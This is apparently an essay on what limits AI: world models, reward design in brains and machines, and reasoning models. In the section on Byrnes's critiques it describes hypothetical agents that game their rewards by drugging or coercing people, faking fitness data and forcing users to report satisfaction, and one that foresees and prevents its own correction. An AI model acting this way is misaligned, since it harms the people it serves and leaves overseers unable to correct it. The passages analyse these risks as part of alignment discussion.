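A robot can succeed with a representation that only loosely matches the world. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) ask when a joint-embedding model recovers the true state exactly. They imagine a world with hidden variables *z*, such as the angles of a robot's joints. An unknown process turns these into images, and the encoder receives only the images. It has recovered the state if its output equals *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection, because the output then contains all the variables, undistorted.

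They assume that the hidden variables are independent of each other, that their overall distribution stays the same over time, and that each variable changes from one moment to the next by a predictable amount plus random noise. They prove that if the variables are Gaussian and tend to persist, with correlation ρ between successive moments, LeJEPA's loss is lowest only when the encoder outputs *Qz*.

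The proof splits each output *h* of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ that add up to 1. The correlation between the outputs at successive moments is then

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\cdots\le\rho$$

Suppose the correlation ρ between a variable's values at one moment and the next is 0.9. A purely quadratic distortion of that variable has a correlation of 0.81, and an output that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. LeJEPA's loss is lower when outputs change less between moments, so any distortion raises it.

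Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse, that within this class of worlds the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. They further proved that if the encoder has recovered the state exactly and the planning objective doesn't change under rotation, the best plan in the representation is also the best plan in the world.

They tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, so that the arm explored its positions evenly in all directions, the match between the representation and the true angles reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. It never exceeded 0.5 when they used recordings of an arm pursuing goals. Planning with the encoder trained on those recordings also produced less direct movements.

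The figure of 0.5 makes the second encoder look worse than it was, because it measures how much of the representation the true angles explain. A linear readout from the representation recovered both angles fairly well at the best setting, with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. The goal-directed recordings also violated several of the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show that the non-Gaussian distribution caused the whole drop.

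Even so, the experiment fits the results from Manhattan, where random walks made better training data than efficient routes. This is awkward for robotics, because most recordings of robots show them attempting tasks. The theorem also covers only the state of the world. A robot must learn the effects of its actions too, and Klindt and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### A stress test

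Five days before the theorem appeared, a group that also included LeCun and Balestriero released *stable-worldmodel*, a set of tests for existing world models (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). They used a simulated task called Push-T, in which an agent has to push a block into a target position. They tested LeWorldModel, another joint-embedding model called PLDM, and DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder. All three learned from recordings of expert play. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

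| Starting positions and goals | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| From expert play | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| From random play | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| From random play, agent in a new colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| From random play, background in a new colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |

LeWorldModel's success rate fell from about half to 6% when the background changed, even though the background has no effect on how the block moves. It did better when the background stayed close to white or turned green, the colour of the target. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model had learned colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

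This is good evidence that a faulty model of the world can hold a robot back, because the planning method stayed the same throughout. But the failure isn't purely one of prediction, because the planner also uses the encoder to judge how close a predicted state is to the goal. A new background can therefore spoil that evaluation even if the predictor works correctly.

### Learned simulators

LeCun's approach is one of several that researchers call world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term also covers video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. A learned simulator does produce pictures, so a person or an AI agent can act inside it as if it were a game.

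Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built a learned simulator of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions, then to copy the players and predict rewards. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own simulation, without access to the real game.

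In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practising in Minecraft itself, and did so in 0.7% of games. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

In tests of intermediate versions, an agent that only copied human players did better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3, so learning to predict video helped even without practice in the simulation. Practice that rewarded the agent for predicted success improved results further, especially at the hardest stages. Prediction and evaluation both contributed, but people again supplied the overall plan, a fixed list of subtasks that guided the agent towards the diamonds.

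To test Dreamer 4's simulation itself, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model, which kept adding large structures the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4's main weakness is its memory, which covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

Another result supports LeCun's hope that machines can learn mostly by watching. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the simulator on all the video but withheld most of the recorded actions. By two measures of image quality, its predictions were nearly as good with 100 hours of actions as with all 2,541. The simulator could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game for which it had only video, with about 80% of the benefit that recorded actions from those regions would have given.

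Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, generates a much wider range of scenes because it trained on varied real video and games. Hafner and colleagues say that such models still struggle with the precise physics of objects and often need many chips to run a single scene. Genie 3 also accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so they couldn't compare it with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft. Imprecise physics and limited controls can make a simulator poor for learning to use a tool, even if it generates many convincing scenes.

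### Why a better predictor can give worse control

In their stress test, Maes and colleagues also compared LeWorldModel's prediction errors in successful and failed attempts. The errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but under each set of conditions they were largely similar for successes and failures. Prediction error was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular plan would work.

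Engineers train a world model to predict accurately and then use it to earn reward, but more accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to more reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

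The mismatch arises partly because rare but serious mistakes barely affect a world model's average error, just as they barely affect a language model's log-loss. MuZero avoids this by training its model to predict only what matters for choosing a move.

Planning adds to the problem because, as in chess, the option that looks best may be the one with the largest error. Suppose a planner has 990 ordinary plans worth 10 points each and ten unusual plans worth 8. It estimates their values with one of two models, whose errors follow a bell curve:

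| Model | Typical error, ordinary plans | Typical error, unusual plans | Average size of error | Planner picks an unusual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 92% of the time |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | almost never |

Model A is about four times as accurate on average, because most plans are ordinary. But its errors on the ten unusual plans are so large that one of those plans usually looks best, and the planner therefore does worse with Model A than with the less accurate model. Searching through more unusual plans would worsen the planner's results further by giving it more chances to find a large error.

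A similar problem may have affected TD-MPC2, another system that Maes and colleagues tested. It succeeded in only 12% of Push-T attempts after learning from fixed recordings, although it does well on other tasks when it can practise in the environment. The researchers found that it chose actions unlike those in the recordings, and they suggest that its predictions for those actions were wrong. An agent that can practise tries such actions and updates its model when they fail.

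Designers of other systems take precautions. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of their robot's hand to about 13 centimetres, because V-JEPA 2's training data included few larger movements. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4 for departing too far from human play. They also avoided training its simulator on recordings selected for success, because that would have made it predict success too often.

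These failures show that average error, the usual measure of prediction, can mislead researchers, since a team that simply minimised it would choose model A. Prediction could still be important, because a perfect world model would remove the mismatch.

### Necessary but not necessarily missing

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for world models in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Each of its goals is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. They assume that for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

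They proved that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out how its environment behaves. If an action leads to a certain state with probability *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of opening a door, and the agent does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, the error in its model of that chance is at most about 0.08. With 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.025. The agent must therefore contain an accurate model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

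In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. If it reliably picks the easier one, its choice reveals which outcome is more likely, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of this method recovered the environment's behaviour with low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

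Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need a world model if it only pursues immediate results. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that theorem to agents that can't.

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model, and they take this as a reason to build such models explicitly. But a theorem about what general agents need doesn't show what present systems lack. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can have a good world model and still fail because it plans badly. They add that their theorem proves only that the model exists within the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

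The theorem also suggests that world models may not need to be built separately. If training on many long tasks produces a capable general agent, it must also have produced a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It cites the theorem as proof that world models are necessary, but it also calls world modelling "a crucial missing piece" for agents built on language models, which needs separate evidence.

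Stuart Russell has remarked that AI has used world models since the 1950s. SHRDLU had an exact model of its blocks, and engineers have long controlled machines with equations that predict their motion. These models were useful within their limits, but having one didn't make a system generally intelligent. LeCun wants a model that a machine can learn for itself and use in unfamiliar situations.

### Language models that control robots

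LeCun thinks larger language models won't lead to this kind of intelligence and AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. Two results from November 2026 count against the strongest form of his view. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind announced that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

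LeCun could reply that his criticism concerns "pure" language models, which only continue a text. The Gemini models also learn from images and video, and Astra can work through a problem before it acts. This defence is fair, but it makes his claim much less important, since companies no longer rely on pure language models to control robots. Systems developed from next-token prediction can now do so, even if their developers have added other things to them.

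The results don't show that these systems understand the physical world as well as a child does. A production line presents similar parts in the same place all day, whereas LeCun's ten-year-old can load a dishwasher in a stranger's kitchen. After the stress test, it would be useful to test the Mercedes-Benz robot under different lighting or with unfamiliar parts. Astra failed in 39 simulated episodes. We can't tell from either result whether prediction, search or evaluation caused the remaining failures, because nobody replaced one component while keeping the others fixed. The results also can't be compared directly with V-JEPA 2's, which came from different robots and tasks.

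LeCun makes a version of the streetlamp critique. He told Manyika that many people in AI believe they already have the right approach and only need to scale it up, and that industry research has become too "corralled". On this view, researchers stay with language models because they are easier to work on than the physical world, which matters more. *Qwen-AgentWorld* similarly argues that research on language-model agents has focused almost exclusively on policies and neglected world models.

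Critics and defenders of prediction therefore both accuse the field of doing what is convenient. The charge also applies to LeCun, who recommends learning from video partly because each clip provides a lot of feedback.

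## The human brain: a general predictor with built-in rewards

LeCun's comparison between language models and four-year-olds relies on the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Researchers disagree about what the brain has that AI lacks. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks researchers have studied how brains and machines learn from rewards but neglected the rewards themselves. Adam Marblestone, who worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, suspects that built-in training signals explain why people learn so much from so little. Others think the brain's intelligence comes almost entirely from prediction.

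### Learning and steering

In *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which doesn't. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its early outputs are useless to the animal, like those of an untrained neural network, but with experience it learns to model the world and make plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome wires it to do specific things, such as raising goosebumps in the cold, and to send rewards to the learning subsystem, for example when a hungry animal eats.

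Byrnes thinks these rewards largely explain why similar learning algorithms produce such different animals. In his deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, and a person's brainstem rewards high social status.

The steering subsystem needs its own senses to do this. A mouse runs away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. This reaction depends on innate detectors in the brainstem. The genome can't attach it to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nothing fixes in advance which of its neurons will respond to birds.

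It is harder to explain how innate rewards become attached to things that didn't exist when those rewards evolved. In Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone says he would feel ashamed if LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly, although no gene refers to LeCun. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. When something small and dark skitters towards a person, the steering subsystem makes them flinch. One predictor learns to forecast the flinch from whatever is active in the cortex, including the concept of a spider. After that, the words "there's a spider on your back" can activate the predictor even though the innate detectors have picked up nothing.

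On this account, the learning subsystem predicts and searches, while both subsystems contribute to evaluation. The steering subsystem supplies the basic rewards, and the learned predictors estimate which thoughts and plans will lead to them, much as a value function does.

In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, because neurons that have to connect correctly without learning probably need distinctive chemical labels. But these regions also control hormones, body temperature and reflexes, so we can't tell from this variety how much of the wiring produces rewards.

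Songbirds provide more direct evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised version. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on both what the bird has learned and what it is doing. Even so, Marblestone describes the details of Byrnes's theory as far from validated.

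### What the reward should be

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes a hypothetical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning that would probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. There is a good reason for this emphasis, since one method of maximising rewards can serve thousands of different reward functions. Byrnes sees the same imbalance in the branch of neuroscience closest to AI, where most research concerns how the cortex and basal ganglia use rewards and hardly any concerns how the hypothalamus and brainstem generate them.

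A small change to a reward function can have a large effect on behavior. AlphaZero gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swapped the two numbers, the program would become superhuman at losing. Its goal would be different, but its methods of predicting and searching would be as good as before.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with what AI systems would want. He fears that a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die. Whether better rewards would make AI more capable is a separate question, and he says much less about it. In *Two Subsystems*, he distinguishes three kinds of built-in drive:

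- drives that a system may need in order to become intelligent, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language
- other human drives, such as sympathy, guilt, hunger and fear of spiders
- drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance

Curiosity and attention drives affect capability. Without a drive to attend to people or technology, a curious machine might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. But Byrnes says that building these drives "doesn't strike me as too hard" and that a competent researcher might manage it in a couple of tries, though he says it could also be very difficult. He doubts that intelligence requires social instincts, because some sociopaths lack many of them and can still understand science and carry out elaborate plans.

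### Byrnes against LeCun, Silver and Sutton

LeCun's proposed agent has a fixed, built-in cost module meant to make the agent feel good when, for example, it perceives joy in nearby people. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes objects that LeCun doesn't say how to build this, and guesses at a method. People would score video frames for how much joy they show, a network would learn to predict the scores, and engineers would freeze that network inside the agent.

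An agent built this way could get top scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin. It could also make films with odd textures that cause the network to give extremely high scores by mistake. As with a flawed world model, a more thorough search is more likely to find such errors.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is running out of useful human data and will have to learn mostly from its own experience. They say that language models could largely do without value functions, exploration and world models because human judgements and human text took their place. Agents that go beyond human knowledge would need all three again, so their diagnosis covers evaluation and search as well as prediction.

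Silver and Sutton also propose rewarding agents for measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. If an expert instead grades an agent's plan before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is.

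In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that such agents could become very powerful but rejects the plan for rewarding them. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise endlessly. If the reward also includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Silver and Sutton had already argued that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error before it does serious harm, though they offer no guarantee. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it.

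He also says that the lack of a safe reward function won't stop companies from building powerful and profitable agents, so he doesn't think reward design limits what agents can do. His paint shaker example suggests that it sometimes could, because an agent that shakes a fitness tracker hasn't made anyone fitter. On that task, a better reward would make the agent more useful as well as safer.

### Evolution's curriculum

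*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, 2016) proposed that different parts of the brain optimise different cost functions, which change as the animal develops and allow it to learn from less data. Marblestone told Patel that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have built many specific ones that switch on at different ages and form a curriculum. In his essay for Asterisk, he says that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals.

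One of his examples is a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants learn to follow another person's gaze. The model starts with a simple innate detector for events in which one object makes another move. The first object is usually a hand, so the model can learn from these events what hands look like. It also has an innate face detector, which helps it find the eyes. Given the assumption that people tend to look towards their hands, it can learn to tell where someone is looking. Following a parent's gaze helps a child to imitate and to understand what other people are thinking.

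These signals direct the infant's learning towards useful information and so improve its model of people, but none of them evaluates a plan. If AI lacks similar training signals, adding them might improve its predictions more than its evaluation of plans.

Patel suggested to Marblestone that the theory would also explain how such a short genome can produce a mind. The human genome has about three billion letters, only some of which concern the brain, so it can't specify the strength of every connection. A reward function may need only one line of code, so a thousand of them would fit easily. But a general learning algorithm can be short too. Marblestone points out that the code for an eight-layer transformer is hardly longer than for a three-layer one. The genome is too small to hold a detailed store of knowledge, but its size doesn't show whether rewards or the learning algorithm matter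 more.

Marblestone also thinks the cortex may predict more flexibly than a language model, which learns only to predict the next token. Any area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sight from a sound or a laugh from a conversation. If so, the brain has both richer rewards and a better predictor, and its efficiency could come from either.

Marblestone finds a third difference in reinforcement learning. Companies commonly reward a language model for a whole attempt if the final answer is right, which strengthens every step, including useless ones. Dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, so the brain can learn which situations are promising before it sees the final result. He finds it "kind of crazy" that language models do so well without value functions. Their success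 is also evidence that they can become quite capable without them.

He calls his view a hunch and says that questions about the brain's architecture, learning rules and rewards are "all commingled". He would like to map the whole mouse brain to separate them. He also suggests that few neuroscientists have taken up Byrnes's ideas because it is hard to name the next experiment or to see how a graduate student would publish a paper on them, which is a version of the streetlamp critique.

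### Hawkins and the cortex

In *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into two systems but regards the cortex as the essential one for intelligence. Byrnes, whose own theory owes something to Hawkins, says Hawkins wants to reverse-engineer the cortex and shows little interest in the older parts of the brain. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values of its own. Byrnes paraphrases him as arguing that a cortex alone does nothing, like a map lying on a table.

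Some of Byrnes's own figures support Hawkins. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain's volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Byrnes concludes that flexible, intelligent behaviour needs a greatly enlarged learning subsystem. Marblestone adds that enlarging the cortex may have taken few genetic changes, since it mostly meant making more of what a mouse already has. But he leans towards thinking that new social instincts gave our ancestors more use for a large cortex, in which case changes in rewards came before the growth of the cortex.

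Byrnes objects to Hawkins's view because nobody plans to build a cortex alone. Someone has to choose goals for the complete system, and its behaviour will depend heavily on that choice. He also points out an inconsistency in Hawkins, who describes "we", the intelligent model in the neocortex, as wanting a better future and struggling against the old brain, even though a model without goals can't want anything.

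This objection shows that an agent needs a source of goals, but it doesn't show that goals are hard to supply. A programmer can give AlphaZero its goal in one line of code, while its networks need millions of games of training. Hawkins could be right that most of the difficult work happens in the cortex. Even then, prediction would be AI's bottleneck only if today's networks were much worse at it than the cortex, and we can't learn that from the proportions of animal brains.

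### Why not sit in a dark room?

Predictive processing gives prediction an even larger role, holding that the brain's basic task is to minimise prediction error and that action is one way to do so. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can remove the error by putting on a coat. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes models of this kind as turning goals and rewards into prior expectations. If goals and rewards can be handled this way, the brain doesn't need a separate component for evaluation.

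The best-known objection is the "dark room problem". An animal that only minimised prediction error should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would be surprising, but animals don't do this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

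Defenders usually reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. They calculate it from the probability that the animal's own model gave to what it sensed, in the same way as a language model's loss on a token. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1/4 to what it normally senses while looking for food, and 1/1,000 to being hungry in the dark. Looking for food then brings 2 bits of surprise and staying hungry in the dark room brings about 10, so the animal leaves.

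But an ordinary predictor would learn from its stay in the room. After a week, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to being hungry in the dark. The surprise would fall to 0.15 bits, and the animal would have no reason to leave. The reply therefore requires expectations that experience can't easily change. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes some of these, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, to natural selection. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark say that certain predictions about the body have high innate precision, meaning they carry a lot of weight against contrary evidence.

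An expectation of being fed that persists through a week of hunger has the same function as a reward for eating. The theory answers the objection by putting the reward inside the predictor, but evolution or a programmer still has to specify that reward.

Seth and colleagues also reply that an agent that minimises error over a long period has to explore now, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. Sun and Firestone (2020) object that people also dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity, and that not all of this is useful exploration. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters, but defend it as a framework that produces testable models of behaviour such as eye movements. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that the solutions available to purely predictive theories either don't fit the evidence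 or would take too much computation.

Exploration shows that a predictor can generate some of its own motivation. An AI system that seeks information to predict better may not need a separate reward for curiosity. It would still need something else to make it prefer curing a disease to counting grains of sand.

### Learning to drive

Byrnes uses driving to argue that AI still lacks the brain's general ability to learn. The human brain evolved long before cars existed, yet a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice. Teaching a machine to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. He doesn't use the example specifically to show that rewards are responsible for the difference.

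Commenters on his post thought the comparison was unfair. One pointed out that a learner driver has grown up around cars, and that people have spent over a century redesigning vehicles, signs and road rules to suit human senses and skills. The first drivers were experienced adults, but they often did things that would make a self-driving company rework its system. Another commenter attributed the gap to prior experience, an environment made for people, and reward functions, but thought that rewards affect how quickly people learn and aren't the main cause of the difference in driving.

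The replies are convincing. A 17-year-old who takes 30 hours of lessons has already been awake for more than 80,000 hours, and has spent much of that time judging distances, avoiding moving objects and guessing what other people will do. The two figures also aren't comparable, because the $5 billion covered inventing a method and building the machines, while the learner's 30 hours cover only the training of one more driver. A company can copy a finished driving program into another car without teaching it again.

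If prior experience explains most of the gap, the example supports LeCun's view more than it supports a theory about rewards, because the learner already has a model of how objects and people move and only has to learn how the car behaves. But this doesn't explain how a child builds such a good model, and Marblestone's innate training signals could be part of the answer.

### One example of general intelligence

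The brain shows that a general predictor can become a general intelligence when it has built-in rewards and learned values, but not that this is the only way. Damage to the hypothalamus can ruin a person's life, but an artificial hypothalamus wouldn't necessarily improve a language model. A system's bottleneck depends on what it already has, and the brain and a language model have different strengths.

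Byrnes points out that a language model learning in pretraining which word usually comes next also learns to produce that word, whereas a person who hears a sentence learns what to expect but repeats it only if they want to. Language models can therefore learn much useful behaviour from human text without the rewards a child needs. In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron, host of the Doom Debates podcast, that these models get their power mainly from imitation, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning. He still expected language models to fall short of brains in some respects, but conceded that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do.

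For now, the brain is a better source of ideas about AI's bottleneck than of evidence, because nobody can change a child's innate rewards, keep the cortex the same and measure the effect on intelligence. Engineers could run a similar experiment on machines by training two copies of a network on the same experience, giving one of them extra signals like those in the model of infant gaze, and comparing how much data each needs to learn new tasks. If the extra signals greatly reduced that amount, Marblestone's hunch would become a good explanation of what AI lacks.

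## Reasoning models and mathematical proof: adding search and a checker to a predictor

Engineers can experiment on a language model much more freely than on a brain. They can add search and evaluation to a finished predictor and measure how much it improves. Companies have done this since 2024 to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In November 2026, a mathematician working with such a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results make the strongest case that language models already predicted well enough and that a lack of search and evaluation was holding them back.

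### Training on answers that a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the developers gave it no worked solutions to imitate, only rewards that a program could compute by fixed rules. The program compared the model's final answer with the known one or ran the model's code, and it also checked that the model had kept its reasoning separate from its answer.

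For each problem, the model writes a group of *G* solutions, and the program gives each one a reward *r*. The training method then scores every solution against the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. A right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. Each right solution therefore scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

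DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model got 15.6% of the problems right on the first try before this training and 77.9% after it. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Newer models do far better, but here the pretraining was the same before and after, so the first-try gain of 62 percentage points came from sampling solutions (a simple kind of search) and checking them.

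The trained model doesn't need the checker to answer a question, because training has changed its weights. It has learned to try an approach, detect a mistake and start again within one long answer. AlphaZero's policy similarly improved by learning from its own searches.

### Does the training add ability or select it?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model use its best existing ones more often. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, then

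$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model can have a higher pass@1 than another model but a lower pass@100. The table compares two invented models. On each attempt, the first has a 5% chance of solving every problem it is given, while the second has an 80% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every problem | 5% | 40% | 99% |
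| 80% on half, 0% on half | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with versions trained further on checkable answers. The trained versions did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. This happened in several model families, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

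If they are right, the predictor could already produce the solutions but lacked a way to select them. Evaluation would then be the main obstacle for anyone who wants one good answer. But prediction would still set the upper limit, because this training could not take the model beyond what it gained in pretraining.

A high pass@k on problems with short numerical answers partly measures luck, so a model may "hold" a solution only in a very weak sense. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would have about a 63% chance of getting any given problem right within 1,000 tries. Luck is a weaker explanation in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests, and Yue and colleagues found that the base models caught up there too.

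Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) by training a small model for longer, with more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many times it tried. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak, but on some mathematics tests pass@k at large *k* stayed the same or fell. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so this was not a clean test of what reinforcement learning can add to pretraining alone.

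*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues, concluding that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning "beyond the base model". A curriculum presents training problems in a planned order. This might help because a model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no signal from it. If easier problems first raise its chance of success from one in a million to one in twenty, some groups of eight attempts will include right answers, and the model can learn from them. On this view, the limit that Yue and colleagues observed may belong to a particular way of training rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

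### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's weights alone and puts the search and evaluation around it. A user supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores results. To pack circles into a square, for example, the scoring program might check that no circles overlap and add up their radii. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the best programs found so far and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
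2. A language model proposes changes to them.
3. The scoring program runs and scores each new version.
4. The promising versions go into the store from which the next prompts draw, with some variety preserved so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's language model had quirks that nobody designed, such as doing better when the prompt included encouragement like "You can do this".

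AlphaEvolve's developers also tested the system with one part removed or replaced at a time. Results got worse without the evolutionary search, and also when a small language model replaced the stronger one, so neither component was enough by itself to match the full system.

AlphaEvolve's loop depends on a score that measures partial progress. In circle packing, a new arrangement can be slightly better than the last one, and the next prompt can build on it. A proof with one false step usually gets no credit, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how close it is to being correct. The major proofs of 2026 therefore needed a different method.

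### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Earlier constructions used a grid based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances.

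OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

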